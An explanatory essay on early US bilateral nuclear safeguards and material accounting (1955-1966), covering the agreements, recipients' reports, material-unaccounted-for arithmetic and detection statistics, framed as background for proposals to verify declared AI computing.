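# Material accounts and records audits in early US bilateral nuclear safeguards, and what they imply for accounting of AI computing

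## What did the United States supply abroad, and why did it want accounts?

From 1955, the United States attached controls, known as bilateral nuclear safeguards, to the reactors and nuclear fuel it supplied to other countries for civil use. Each recipient signed an agreement for cooperation with the United States, in which it promised to keep the supplies out of any military programme, to keep and report records, and to admit American staff to check the figures. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was in charge of atomic energy from 1947 to 1975, ran the system until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, began to take it over in 1963. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for overseeing artificial intelligence are similar in that a company would declare what its AI chips have computed and an outsider would check whether the declared amounts add up.

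By mid-1965 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements in force with 37 countries, and through 1964 it had sold or leased them nuclear material worth $117.5 million. Five American-built power reactors were ready to run abroad, and another 55 research and test reactors existed or were on the way. Senator Albert Gore, who chaired the congressional subcommittee on these agreements, gave these totals in a June 1965 speech. The speech is printed in *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), the hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. Gore thought that politics had too often decided the recipients. He also noted that some developing countries had run their reactor for a short time and then shut it down, though a shutdown does not remove the fuel from the country.

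The United States had diplomatic and commercial reasons to supply nuclear technology, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's International Assistance Program*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) history of its foreign aid. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. President Eisenhower had promised the United Nations in December 1953 that the United States would share the peaceful uses of the atom, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The government hoped to draw friendly countries closer and resist Soviet influence, and American manufacturers wanted a foreign market while they still led their Canadian and European competitors. The government made grants for 26 research reactors and subsidised the fuel, and it asked for oversight in return. Officials also expected American reactor designs, which needed enriched fuel, to tie buyers to American and IAEA controls.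 Recipients that wanted more fuel therefore had a reason to keep their reports in order.

### The route of the fuel

The accounts had to track two substances, uranium-235 and plutonium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. About 0.7 per cent is U-235, whose atoms split readily when struck by a neutron, releasing heat and more neutrons that can split other atoms. Nearly all the rest is U-238. A separation plant makes enriched uranium by raising the share of U-235. Uranium enriched to a few per cent can fuel the usual American type of power reactor. Uranium enriched to around 90 per cent can be used in a bomb, and some research and testing reactors also used it.

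Plutonium is very rare in nature. It forms inside a reactor when U-238 in the fuel captures a neutron, so a reactor uses up one potential bomb material while it makes another. A bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in April 1965 that the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts could produce more than 100 kilograms a year.

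Enriched uranium commonly arrives at a fuel fabrication plant as uranium hexafluoride, shipped in cylinders. The plant converts it into an oxide or another usable form, shapes that into pellets or plates, and seals these in metal to make fuel elements. The General Accounting Office (1967), Congress's auditor, described one such plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, which also recovered uranium from scrap. Material in these plants is loose, in the form of powder, solution, metal and residues, and some is lost in normal operation.

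At the reactor, the material is held in fuel elements that can be counted. Fresh elements are kept in a store, others are in the core, and used ones cool under water. After cooling, the spent fuel goes to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves it and separates the plutonium and the remaining uranium from the radioactive waste. The material is then loose again, and part of it is now plutonium.

A February 1965 paper by the AEC's Division of International Affairs, printed with the hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, treats fabrication and reprocessing plants as the places with more opportunity for diversion, the removal of material from its agreed use to an unauthorised one, because loose material is easy to carry off. Loose material is also easy to sample and analyse. A finished fuel element is hard to remove unnoticed, but taking a sample ruins it, and elements are expensive.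 The account for research reactor fuel therefore opened when the fuel was made and closed when the spent fuel was analysed at reprocessing. The AEC concluded that controls had to apply at every stage, so that the figures from one could be checked against those from the next. It also admitted that by 1965 nearly all its experience came from reactors and very little from fabrication and reprocessing plants.

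### Research agreements and power agreements

The Atomic Energy Act of 30 August 1954 made these exports possible. The government still owned all special nuclear material (the law's term for plutonium and enriched uranium), as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1955) explained to Congress, but the Act let private firms hold it under licence and let the AEC supply it to friendly nations. Before any such supply, Section 123, reprinted in *The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation* (1957), required an agreement in which the other party guaranteed that it would maintain safeguards, not use the material for military purposes, and not transfer it to anyone without authorisation.

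Eisenhower (1955) approved the first proposed agreement, with Turkey, on 3 May 1955, in *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*. According to the White House, Turkey could lease up to 6 kilograms of U-235 from the 100 kilograms he had released for research abroad. The agreement with Israel of 12 July, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), followed the same pattern. Israel could hold at most 6 kilograms of U-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, which is 30 kilograms of uranium at the full 20 per cent. It could hold somewhat more while used elements were cooling or in transit. Israel had to return used elements to the AEC in the state in which they left the reactor, and all leased fuel when the agreement ended. It also had to report to the AEC annually and allow visits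 on request.

These limits alone provided much of the protection that safeguards were meant to give. The AEC wrote in a 1965 paper that the early agreements supplied only items of little or no military significance, and that their modest rights of observation had proved entirely adequate for these. That judgement seems fair for 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, but it does not extend to the highly enriched fuel that, according to the same paper, many research reactors were using by then.

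Power reactors needed far more fuel than research reactors and made plutonium in quantity, so they required a broader agreement. Australia signed one on 20 June 1956, the first to provide for the sale of power-reactor fuel under a new presidential allocation, according to *Atom Power* (1956), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. The Netherlands signed two days later. Its agreement, published in the *Tractatenblad* as *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (1956), replaced a research agreement less than a year old. The AEC would sell the Dutch up to 500 kilograms of U-235 over ten years, again at no more than 20 per cent enrichment, except for some at up to 90 per cent for a testing reactor. Only the AEC, or a plant it accepted, could reprocess the fuel. The United States also had the first option on any plutonium the Dutch did not need for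 peaceful purposes.

The 500-kilogram limit applied to what the Dutch government bought, minus what it sold back or passed on with American approval. Another clause limited the stock in the country at any time to what its reactors needed for a full load, plus an allowance for fuel in transit or cooling. Applying either limit required a running record of what had come in and what had left, so the agreement needed some accounting even if no one suspected the Netherlands of cheating.

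The number of agreements grew quickly. In mid-1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1957) counted 36 in force, 7 of them covering power reactors, though only two American reactors were running abroad. That July, Eisenhower's allocations for foreign reactors reached 50,000 kilograms of uranium. According to its 1965 paper, the AEC secured broad rights before the large reactors existed, above all the right of inspectors to go wherever they needed to account for the material, and left the detailed techniques to develop over the following years.

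### A lender's books

The AEC already kept accounts of nuclear material at home, for financial reasons that had little to do with foreign bombs. According to the NRC's *Material Control and Accounting*, the government owned all the special nuclear material in the early years and lent it to scientists and organisations, so it had a duty to keep track of its property. The procedures recorded deposits and withdrawals much as a bank does, but the AEC could not simply count the material as a bank counts money. It had to weigh the material and assay it, which means analysing its contents in a laboratory. Every entry in the books therefore carried a measurement error, so some difference between the recorded and measured stock, called "material unaccounted for", was normal.

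Until 1954 nearly all the material was in government plants that contractors ran at the government's cost, so the AEC could tell them how to keep accounts. According to the General Accounting Office, contractors measured and recorded what they received, produced and shipped, and took physical inventories to check what was actually there. The records were also meant to show where in a plant losses occurred, so that someone could investigate. George (1963), in *Effect of the Stanford Research Institute Study and of Private Ownership*, traced the later move to privately owned plants that were fully responsible for their losses.

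At the end of 1966 the Apollo plant held about 1,625 kilograms of U-235 worth about $19.5 million, or $12,000 a kilogram. In 1955 the AEC had decided to rely mainly on the material's value to motivate private firms to protect it. Its licensees, the private firms that held material under the new Act, had to keep records of receipts, inventories and transfers, but the AEC imposed no stricter accounting rules on them. The AEC reasoned that prudent businessmen would take care of something so expensive if they had to pay for losses, and that severe criminal penalties would also protect the national interest. It moved away from this policy in 1966, a year after Apollo had failed to account for a large quantity of enriched uranium.

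The domestic reasoning of 1955 could not work abroad. American criminal law did not bind a foreign government, and a charge of $12,000 a kilogram would hardly have deterred one that wanted a weapon. The AEC's interest as a lender also faded once it began selling fuel to the Dutch and others instead of leasing it. From then on, the United States wanted foreign accounts mainly because it feared diversion.

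### Dishonest employees and dishonest governments

Just after the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to keep civil atomic energy out of weapons. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned and run at least the critical plants. After it failed, planners turned to accounts as a second choice. Each nation would continue to run its own plants, and an outside body would check what happened to the material. The AEC's 1965 paper explains how such a check differs from a government's check on its own industry.

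At home, the AEC could presume that managers and nearly all their staff followed national policy, so a theft would involve one person or a few, and probably small amounts. Abroad, the main threat was a government that decided to divert material with the help of the plant's managers and entire workforce. International inspectors therefore could not count on an honest manager, who is a domestic auditor's most useful source of help.

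The two systems also had different purposes. A domestic system helped the government use costly material economically, so it had to establish how much each plant had produced, used and kept. International safeguards had to establish only whether any material had left for an unauthorised use. If an inspector could be sure of that by some other means, the quantity that remained was of no particular importance. The AEC gave the example of the seals that the IAEA had placed on the Yankee reactor. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the thing it closes, whatever the amount inside. The paper still called for estimates of plutonium production and as many cross-checks as possible, because no such assurance was absolute. Seals are also poorly suited to a working fabrication plant, where powder moves from bench to bench all day.

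Paper records are also worth less when the government itself may be dishonest. An employee who steals material has to get around records his employer keeps, but a government can write its own, and the AEC expected that one intent on diversion would have to devise a false set. It concluded that records within a single country served chiefly to tell inspectors where to look. They were a real control when material crossed a border, because the sender and the receiver, under different governments, each had a record of the same shipment. American supply had this advantage, since the AEC knew what it had shipped and could measure what returned when spent fuel came back to the United States for reprocessing. In between, it depended on the recipient's reports and its own inspectors' visits.

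## What did recipients have to record and report?

Israel's reporting duties under its 1955 agreement with the United States take up one paragraph of Article VI (United Nations *Treaty Series*). Israel had to record the power levels at which its research reactors ran and the burn-up of their fuel, meaning the amount of fuel consumed or the energy drawn from it, and report both to the AEC every year. If the AEC asked, Israel also had to let AEC representatives observe the leased fuel and the reactor from time to time. One volume of the United Nations *Treaty Series* (1956) lists civil nuclear agreements that the United States signed with nine other countries between 15 June and 8 August 1955.

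Israel did not have to state how much fuel it held, where it kept the fuel, or how much plutonium had formed in it. The agreement set no form, unit or due date for the annual report. AEC representatives could observe the material and the reactor, but they had no express right to read the records behind the report. Israel had to keep records only for research reactors it built under the agreement, so the duty did not cover a reactor built without American help.

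These gaps mattered less when a recipient received finished fuel elements and returned them unopened, as Israel had to, because it then had no processing losses to report. The AEC had its own figures for the fuel it shipped and the fuel that came back, and the power and burn-up records covered the time in the reactor. In June 1964, A. A. Wells, the AEC's director of international affairs, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he believed American plants had made all the fuel elements for the research reactors of six countries, including Argentina, Greece and Iran.

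The Israeli government owed these reports even if it did not run the reactor. It could authorise private bodies to build and operate reactors on leased fuel, but only if it kept enough control over the material and the reactor to meet its obligations.

The duties also had an end date, since the 1955 agreement ran for five years, though it could be renewed. In April 1965 an extended version, which by then allowed 10 kilograms of U-235, was due to lapse before Congress could complete its 30-day review of a renewal. American control during the gap depended on an assurance from Israel. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Israel had promised to treat the material and facilities as still subject to the agreement's terms.

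### The comprehensive agreements

From 1956 the AEC negotiated broader terms that it called comprehensive safeguards. Wells said in 1964 that the early research agreements had very simple safeguards, while comprehensive safeguards could protect material even in the quantities that power reactors needed. By then countries with only small reactors were also moving to the broader terms. An amendment that year moved Iran from minimal to comprehensive safeguards. It also let Iran receive uranium enriched to 90 per cent, because the AEC had found fuel elements of that grade more economical. The agreement allowed up to 6 kilograms per core loading, and Wells said the usual amount was 3 to 4. The early limit of 20 per cent no longer applied to such reactors.

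The safeguards rights are in Article XIII of the 1956 Australian agreement, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1966), and in Article VI of the 1963 Indian agreement for the Tarapur power station near Bombay. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, told Congress that the Indian terms differed somewhat in form from those in other power agreements but were the same in substance. One description therefore covers many of the agreements.

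The AEC gave that description in its February 1965 paper and added that the IAEA's founding charter, its Statute, contained the same system of rights "in almost identical words". Article XII of the Statute appears in the IAEA's *Safeguards Related Articles from the Statute of International Atomic Energy Agency*. The table compares Israel's terms with the AEC's summary and the Statute.

| Subject | Israel, 1955 | Comprehensive agreements, in the AEC's summary | IAEA Statute, Article XII |
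|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Reactor power and fuel burn-up | Records that the AEC considers satisfactory | Operating records that help to account for material used or produced |
| Reports | Once a year, on power and burn-up | Periodic material balance reports | Progress reports, when the Agency calls for them |
| Access | Observation of leased material and the reactor, on request | Inspectors at all times, in all places and to all data needed to account for material | The same, and also to people whose work involves the safeguarded items |
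| Design of facilities | No clause | AEC approves whether safeguards can work there | Agency approves on the same ground, and checks military purpose, health and safety |
| Reprocessing | Used fuel goes back to the AEC unaltered | AEC approves the means | Agency approves the means |
| Material produced | No separate clause | Safeguards follow it through each generation | Safeguards continue on what reprocessing recovers |

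The agreement on substance is close, as the AEC claimed, but the AEC's summary leaves out some of the Statute's detail, including the inspectors' access to people. The Statute also lets a state insist that its own officials accompany the inspectors, as long as this does not delay or impede them. That condition matters for accounting because a state that could delay a visit would gain time to correct its books or move material.

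**Records.** The main change from 1955 was the purpose of the records. Israel's records covered how a reactor was run, while operating records under the Statute serve to account for both special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and source material, which includes natural uranium. Natural uranium had to be included because a country could put undeclared amounts of it into a reactor and make plutonium without touching any US-supplied fuel.

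The AEC thought the whole system rested on its right of access. This right covered data as well as places, so the AEC could compare a recipient's reports with the records behind them. Access extended only as far as was necessary to account for the material and to check that its use was peaceful.

Approval of a plant's design matters to bookkeeping because the layout determines where anyone can weigh, sample or count what passes through. If powder can leave a room by several routes and staff weigh it at only one, even well-kept records can miss some of it. The Statute lets the Agency disapprove a design only on stated grounds, so the Agency could not reject a reactor for being uneconomical.

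**Reprocessing.** The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom* (1959) contains the text of a November 1958 agreement under which the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered to reprocess fuel for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), a group of six countries. The AEC would charge its American domestic prices and had to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing the service. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, nobody could alter the form or content of used fuel elements before delivery, a rule carried over from the small research agreements of 1955. The recovered material normally went back to Euratom, so the AEC could measure the plutonium and remaining uranium without keeping either.

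The agreements differed most over surplus plutonium. Neither the bilateral agreements nor the Statute allowed the inspecting authority to take away plutonium that a country was using peacefully under safeguards. For any surplus, the Dutch agreement of 1956 gave the United States the first option. Euratom's gave the IAEA the first option to buy, at the American fuel price, and the United States stood ready to buy if the IAEA did not. Under the Statute, a country deposits its surplus with the IAEA, which must return it promptly when the country needs it for a permitted use. The AEC called these mechanisms comparable, and they were in purpose, but only a sale removed the plutonium for good. All of them required someone to know how much plutonium the country had produced and how much it needed.

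### Following material that the United States never supplied

The AEC used the word "pursuit" for the rule that safeguards extend to whatever a recipient produces with supplied material or equipment. Suppose the United States sells enriched fuel for a reactor, and the owner recovers the plutonium that forms in it. If the owner then puts that plutonium into a second reactor with natural uranium from another supplier, the new plutonium that forms from the uranium also comes under safeguards, even though neither the second reactor nor its uranium was American. The recipient therefore had to track the origin of each quantity of material as well as its size.

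The IAEA's Statute gave it rights as broad as the AEC's, but its first detailed procedures, which its Board approved in January 1961, used only part of them. The procedures covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, small research facilities and the material in them, and only the first generation of produced material. The Agency did not apply safeguards to what it supplied if a country's total peaceful holdings were no more than 200 grams of plutonium or fully enriched uranium. The threshold for natural uranium was 10 tonnes.

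The 1961 procedures also contained a rule for reactors that ran partly on supplied fuel and were not themselves under safeguards. All the plutonium from such a reactor came under safeguards, and so had to be in the accounts, if the supplied fuel let the reactor run at more than twice the power it could otherwise reach. A reactor capable of 10 megawatts on its own fuel would qualify if the supplied fuel raised it to 25 megawatts, but not if it raised it to 15.

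By 1966 the IAEA had more thorough arrangements for tracing origin. When it took over the Australian safeguards that September, Australia and the United States had to prepare a joint list of everything in Australia subject to their agreement. The IAEA divided the list into supplied and produced items, facilities that contained them, and exempt material. A plant from any supplier went on the list while it held listed material and came off when the material left. There was also a list for the United States. If Australia sent it plutonium made from American fuel, the United States promised not to use that plutonium for any military purpose. Both governments received copies of the lists at least once a year.

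### The material balance report

The AEC based its safeguards on records of the receipt, production, consumption, transfer and present location of all nuclear material. The recipient government periodically summarised these records in a material balance report. For a reactor, receipts were deliveries of fuel, consumption was the U-235 burned, production was the plutonium formed, and transfers were mainly used fuel elements sent for reprocessing. A fabrication plant also had to record losses. The AEC compared the report with its own shipping records, and its inspectors used the recorded locations to know where to go.

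A total weight of uranium would have meant little without the enrichment. The U-235 in the 30 kilograms of uranium that Israel could hold would fit into less than 7 kilograms at 90 per cent enrichment. The only form that the AEC gave Congress in 1964 was the one its own inspectors filled in after a visit, so it is only indirect evidence of the recipient's form. It has separate columns for natural uranium, uranium enriched to below 10 per cent, about 20 per cent and about 90 per cent, plutonium, and other material. To fill in those columns, inspectors would have needed equally detailed figures from the recipient.

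Each reactor, laboratory or plant kept its own records. Some countries also had a central office that kept national records, and a government agency was responsible for carrying out the agreement. A wrong number in the final report could therefore be a false entry or a mistake in copying the plant's records into the national ones.

The AEC described the reports to Congress as periodic without giving an interval. Israel's 1955 duty was to report annually, but only on power and burn-up. The Australian arrangement of 1966 had much tighter deadlines, although the two governments sent its notices jointly to the IAEA. They normally had to give notice of a shipment within two weeks after it reached Australia, but could report shipments of up to one tonne of source material every three months. They had to announce transfers out of Australia at least two weeks ahead.

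Those notices had to give, where relevant, the nuclear and chemical composition of the material, its physical form and quantity, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the names of the sender and receiver. The IAEA could use these details to match a receipt in one country's books to a shipment in the other's. If the dates differed, it could tell whether a quantity missing from both stocks was in transit.

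Losses were the hardest entries to judge. The AEC expected some losses in fabrication and reprocessing, and the recipient listed and explained them in its report. The recipient had to report an unusual loss immediately, and the AEC could then arrange a special inspection. The AEC also compared the reported losses with past losses in similar processes. But a recipient no longer had to show anyone the material it had entered as lost, so a government that wanted to divert material had a reason to overstate its losses modestly and regularly. The AEC's comparisons could expose a large overstatement, although a small one would be hard to distinguish from the losses of an inefficient plant.

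### What the AEC could work out

The simplest calculation needed only the AEC's own sales and returns. The 1958 agreement let Euratom buy up to 30,000 kilograms of U-235, a net limit like the Dutch one. If the AEC had sold 31,000 kilograms and received 4,000 back, for example, the net amount was 27,000 and Euratom could buy another 3,000. The AEC could tell from this figure whether Euratom was within its limit, but not whether the material was still in Europe, because U-235 burned in a reactor remained in the net amount.

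The AEC could use Israel's burn-up figures to predict how much U-235 would come back. For example, if it shipped a batch of elements containing 3,000 grams of U-235 and Israel reported that 400 had burned, the reprocessing plant should find about 2,600. A large shortfall would mean that the burn-up figure was wrong or that some fuel had gone elsewhere. The AEC could make this comparison only after the elements had been used, cooled and shipped to the plant. Until then, it could check the burn-up figures against the power levels, because the energy a reactor produces depends on how many atoms it splits.

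Plutonium was harder to calculate. The AEC could estimate it from the reactor's power history, but acknowledged in its 1965 paper that power readings do not convert to plutonium with high precision and that the reactor's operator controls the instruments. The power records therefore gave only a rough estimate to compare with the reprocessing plant's measurement. That comparison was most useful if the reactor's operator did not also run the plant.

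A reactor's maximum heat output limits how much plutonium it can make in a year, so design information gave the AEC an upper bound on production, whatever the reactor's log contained. The IAEA's 1961 procedures already used capacity in a similar way. After an inspection at a reactor's first start-up, the Agency's Board could assess the highest power at which the reactor could run continuously. A reactor below 3 megawatts of heat was exempt from safeguards on the facility itself, provided that all the exempt reactors in the country totaled no more than 6 megawatts.

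The AEC could divide a fabrication plant's reported loss by the quantity processed and compare that loss rate with the rate at another plant doing similar work. The right of access then let inspectors weigh and sample the stock themselves. Without that right, the AEC would have had to calculate the expected stock from the recipient's figures and compare it with the stock the recipient reported.

The two sides could still disagree about a calculation, especially for plutonium that nobody had yet separated and measured. Under the 1966 Australian arrangement, each government reported the plutonium it had produced, and safeguards applied from the moment the plutonium formed, even though the report came later. The IAEA could verify the calculation, and if the parties disagreed, its figure stood until they settled the matter.

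## How does a material balance work, and what is unaccounted material?

A recipient's report could agree with the AEC's shipping records without showing whether the material was still there. To check, staff have to count, weigh and analyse the material in one place. They then compare this physical inventory with the books for the time since the last one. Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, call the place a material balance area and the time between one inventory and the next a material balance period. The area can be a whole plant, a workshop or a store.

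The accountant has some freedom in drawing the area's boundary, and a poor choice spoils the account. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a training manual from the Los Alamos laboratory, recommended a boundary at which staff can measure everything that crosses it. The manual's other advice was to take inventories when the machinery is as empty as possible. The balance is then a single line of arithmetic:

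MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − measured losses − closing inventory

The opening inventory is the closing inventory of the period before, and the next three terms come from the records. Together these four terms give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there. The closing inventory is the amount staff find. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the closing inventory, so it is positive when staff find less than the book inventory and negative when they find more. If staff measured exactly and recorded every movement, and nobody stole anything, MUF would always be zero. In a reactor, the balance also needs terms for the U-235 burned and the plutonium formed, which the operator has to calculate.

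Measured losses have their own term because operators know about some of the material that leaves as waste. In *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966), a survey of the Apollo fuel plant, the AEC's Division of Nuclear Materials Management counted as "loss" all material that had come in but had neither been shipped nor found in the inventory. The surveyors then subtracted accidents, normal operating losses, and discharges to sewers, chimneys and burial grounds, and the remainder was MUF. Suppose an empty plant receives 100 kilograms, ships 90 and finds 7 in stock. Its loss is 3 kilograms, and if its records show 2 kilograms in the waste water, its MUF is 1 kilogram. Overstating the measured losses therefore lowers the MUF, and waste is among the hardest things in a plant to measure.

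Accounting for stores of sealed cans or finished fuel elements takes less arithmetic. Staff count the items, check the serial numbers and seals, and remeasure a random sample. Pillay described two kinds of measurement for the sample. A quick pass-or-fail test is enough to find a few cans that someone has emptied, but only a precise measurement will show that someone has taken a little material from each of many cans. MUF arises mainly at fabrication and reprocessing plants.

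### Where the errors come from

In an invented example, staff weigh a can of uranium oxide powder, subtract the weight of the can, and get 10 kilograms. A laboratory analyses a small sample and finds that uranium makes up 88 per cent of the powder and U-235 makes up 20 per cent of the uranium. The can therefore holds 10 × 0.88 × 0.20 = 1.76 kilograms of U-235. The scale may be slightly off, or the powder may have dried out since the last weighing. The sample may differ from the rest of the powder, and the laboratory's method also has some error.

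Independent errors partly cancel, so when measured quantities are multiplied, their percentage errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the error is 0.1 per cent in weighing, 0.3 in sampling and 0.2 in analysis, the error in the U-235 figure is √(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.37 per cent. Most of that comes from sampling, so a better scale would hardly reduce it.

Scrap is harder to sample than a well-mixed powder. At the Apollo plant, the AEC's surveyors sent material from 34 stored items to a government laboratory. The totals agreed well with the plant's figures, but the surveyors considered many of the differences for individual items excessive. They had expected this, because the items included sludge, ash and other uneven residues.

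Early safeguards relied heavily on chemical analysis. During the 1960s they moved towards nondestructive assay, according to the Los Alamos paper *Development of nuclear materials accounting for international safeguards* (1991). This method uses an instrument to measure the radiation from an object without anyone opening it, which is convenient but can be less accurate. The Apollo surveyors measured used air filters this way and noted that field measurements could not match the 5 to 10 per cent agreement possible in a laboratory.

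Some material escapes measurement because it has settled inside pipes, ducts and filters. Accountants call this material holdup. Apollo's inventory left out 704 of the 731 used filters it had in storage. The Department of Energy's *Semi-Annual Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* (1978) describes a much larger case. At the Hanford site in Washington State, new instruments measured plutonium inside the equipment of more than 40 glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets that workers reach into through fixed gloves. The measurements added 35.9 kilograms of plutonium to the books, enough for several bombs. Earlier inventories had left this plutonium out, so earlier balances had shown it as missing.

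Bookkeeping can also produce large apparent losses. Argonne National Laboratory showed an apparent loss of 13.5 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium over the same six months. The department traced it to an error in calculating how much fuel reactors had burned and to old differences between shippers' and receivers' measurements, which staff had wrongly entered as normal operating losses. At a plant in Piketon, Ohio, 25.7 kilograms seemed to disappear from the account for uranium above 20 per cent enrichment. More than 60 per cent of that came from blending enriched scrap with less enriched material, which brought the blend below 20 per cent and moved its U-235 to another account.

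These explanations come from the department, which had an interest in finding harmless causes for its own contractors' figures. Still, it conceded that accounting statistics alone could not show with absolute certainty that nobody had stolen anything. It based its conclusion that there had been no significant theft partly on the absence of physical signs of an attempt.

### Random and systematic errors

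A random error changes from one measurement to the next, while a systematic error stays the same. Draughts or vibration may make a scale read a few grams high on one can and a few grams low on the next. A badly calibrated scale may read every can too high.

Suppose 100 kilograms arrive in 25 cans of 4 kilograms, and the scale has a random error of 1.5 per cent on each can, or 0.06 kilograms. The errors partly cancel, so the error on the total is √25 × 0.06 = 0.3 kilograms, or 0.3 per cent. A calibration fault of 0.3 per cent would also put the total off by 0.3 kilograms. As more cans arrive, the random error becomes a smaller share of the total, while the calibration error stays at 0.3 per cent.

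Systematic errors can partly cancel. If a plant weighs its receipts and shipments on the same faulty scale, most of the error drops out of the balance, because receipts are added and shipments are subtracted. If the scale reads 0.3 per cent high, a plant that receives 100 kilograms and ships 95 would have an error of only 0.015 kilograms from the transfers. Errors do not cancel this way when the material arrives as one chemical compound and leaves as another, since each compound needs its own method of analysis.

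### A worked example

This example applies the usual arithmetic to an invented plant. The plant begins a period with 40 kilograms of U-235, receives 100, ships 95, records no losses and finds 44.2 at the end. The errors are independent, at 0.5 per cent on each inventory and 0.3 per cent on each transfer total. Inventories have the larger error because they include half-processed material.

| Entry | Amount (kg) | Error | Standard deviation (kg) | Square |
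|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 40.0 | 0.5% | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Receipts | 100.0 | 0.3% | 0.300 | 0.090 |
| Shipments | 95.0 | 0.3% | 0.285 | 0.081 |
| Measured losses | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Closing inventory | 44.2 | 0.5% | 0.221 | 0.049 |
| MUF | 0.8 | | 0.51 | 0.260 |

The book inventory is 40 + 100 − 95 = 45 kilograms, so the MUF is 0.8 kilograms. The standard deviation measures how widely a figure scatters. For the MUF, it is the square root of the summed squares of the individual measurements' standard deviations, or about 0.51 kilograms. The limit of error is twice that, about 1.02 kilograms. If nothing is missing, about 95 per cent of MUFs will fall between −1.02 and +1.02 kilograms, so accountants treat a MUF inside that range as one that measurement error could have produced.

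The MUF of 0.8 kilograms is inside the limit and raises no alarm, but material could still have been removed. A plant that had lost nothing would show a shortage at least this large in only about 6 per cent of periods. If someone had removed 1.5 kilograms while the measurements overstated the remaining stock by 0.7, the balance would look the same. Two standard deviations either side of 0.8 gives a range for the true loss from slightly below zero to about 1.8 kilograms, and the balance rules out very little within that range.

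If someone steals exactly 1 kilogram, the expected MUF is 1.0 kilogram instead of zero, with the same scatter around it. The alarm level of 1.02 kilograms is just above that expected value, so about half of such thefts produce a MUF below the alarm level.

| Amount removed in the period (kg) | Chance that the MUF exceeds 1.02 kg |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1.0 | 48% |
| 1.5 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 97% |

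At any plant, a theft equal to the limit of error has an even chance of going unnoticed. To be caught 95 times in 100, a theft must be about 1.8 times the limit, or nearly 1.9 kilograms here.

If the plant lowered its alarm threshold to one standard deviation, 0.51 kilograms, it would detect a 1-kilogram theft about 83 per cent of the time, but roughly one in six periods without a theft would also set off the alarm. Pillay stated the general rule that, for a given set of measurements, fewer false alarms mean more misses. Only better measurement reduces both. In this plant, errors on transfers account for about two thirds of the sum of squared errors, so halving them would bring the limit down to 0.73 kilograms, while halving the errors on inventories would bring it down only to 0.88.

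Investigators should also look into a large negative MUF. It means that some figure is wrong, and the plant may hold unrecorded material. A thief could later remove that material without causing a shortage in the accounts.

### Many periods in a row

John Jaech, co-author of the paper on subdividing balances, described how the errors behave over time in the journal of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (1974), the professional society for nuclear accountants. In his model an observed MUF is the true MUF plus the errors of the two inventories, a random error in the period's transfers and a systematic error that is the same in every period. His limit of error is

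LE = 2√(2σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of one inventory's error, σ₂ that of the systematic error and σ₃ that of the random transfer error. The inventory term has a factor of two because every balance contains two inventories. Neighbouring MUFs are also linked. If staff overstate the closing stock by 0.3 kilograms, this period's MUF is 0.3 too low and the next one is 0.3 too high.

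The formula treats random and systematic errors alike for one period, but they add up differently over several. Suppose the invented plant runs for twelve periods with the same transfers in each. The inventories in between cancel, because each closes one period and opens the next, so only the errors on the transfers build up. These have a standard deviation of about 0.41 kilograms in one period. If they are random, the standard deviation over twelve periods is √12 times as large, or 1.4 kilograms. If they are entirely systematic, they all go in the same direction, and it is twelve times as large, or 5.0 kilograms. The limit of error for the year, from transfers alone, is 2.9 kilograms if the errors are random and 9.9 if they are systematic.

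Suppose an employee takes 0.2 kilograms in every period. No single balance is likely to show the theft, but by the end of the second year he has taken 4.8 kilograms. If the measurement errors are random, the limit for two years is about 4.1 kilograms, so the theft will more likely than not be detected. If the errors are systematic, the limit is almost 20 kilograms and keeps growing faster than the amount stolen. Steady theft and a steady bias in a scale also both produce a steady MUF, so the bookkeeper cannot easily tell them apart unless someone checks the scale against a known weight.

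In a letter in the same issue of the journal, James Lovett gave a hypothetical year of monthly balances. Each inventory was uncertain by ±3 units and each month's transfers by ±2, so a single month's balance was uncertain by √(3² + 3² + 2²), or ±4.7. The largest monthly MUF was 2.1, well within that uncertainty. But the twelve MUFs added up to 10.0, which was more than the year's uncertainty of √(3² + 3² + 12 × 2²), or ±8.1.

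Lovett still had doubts about frequent inventories. Twelve monthly balances allow 144 statistical tests, on single months, runs of months and averages. Some of his tests called for an investigation and many did not, which would let the operator argue that nothing was wrong. He conceded that the monthly figures were useful for ruling out the possibility that someone had taken all 10 units at once, and for identifying a possible unrecognised loss of about 0.83 units a month. But his uncertainty of ±8.1 for the year assumes that the errors of different months are independent. If the ±2 on transfers were entirely systematic, the uncertainty for the year would be about ±24, and 10.0 would be well within it.

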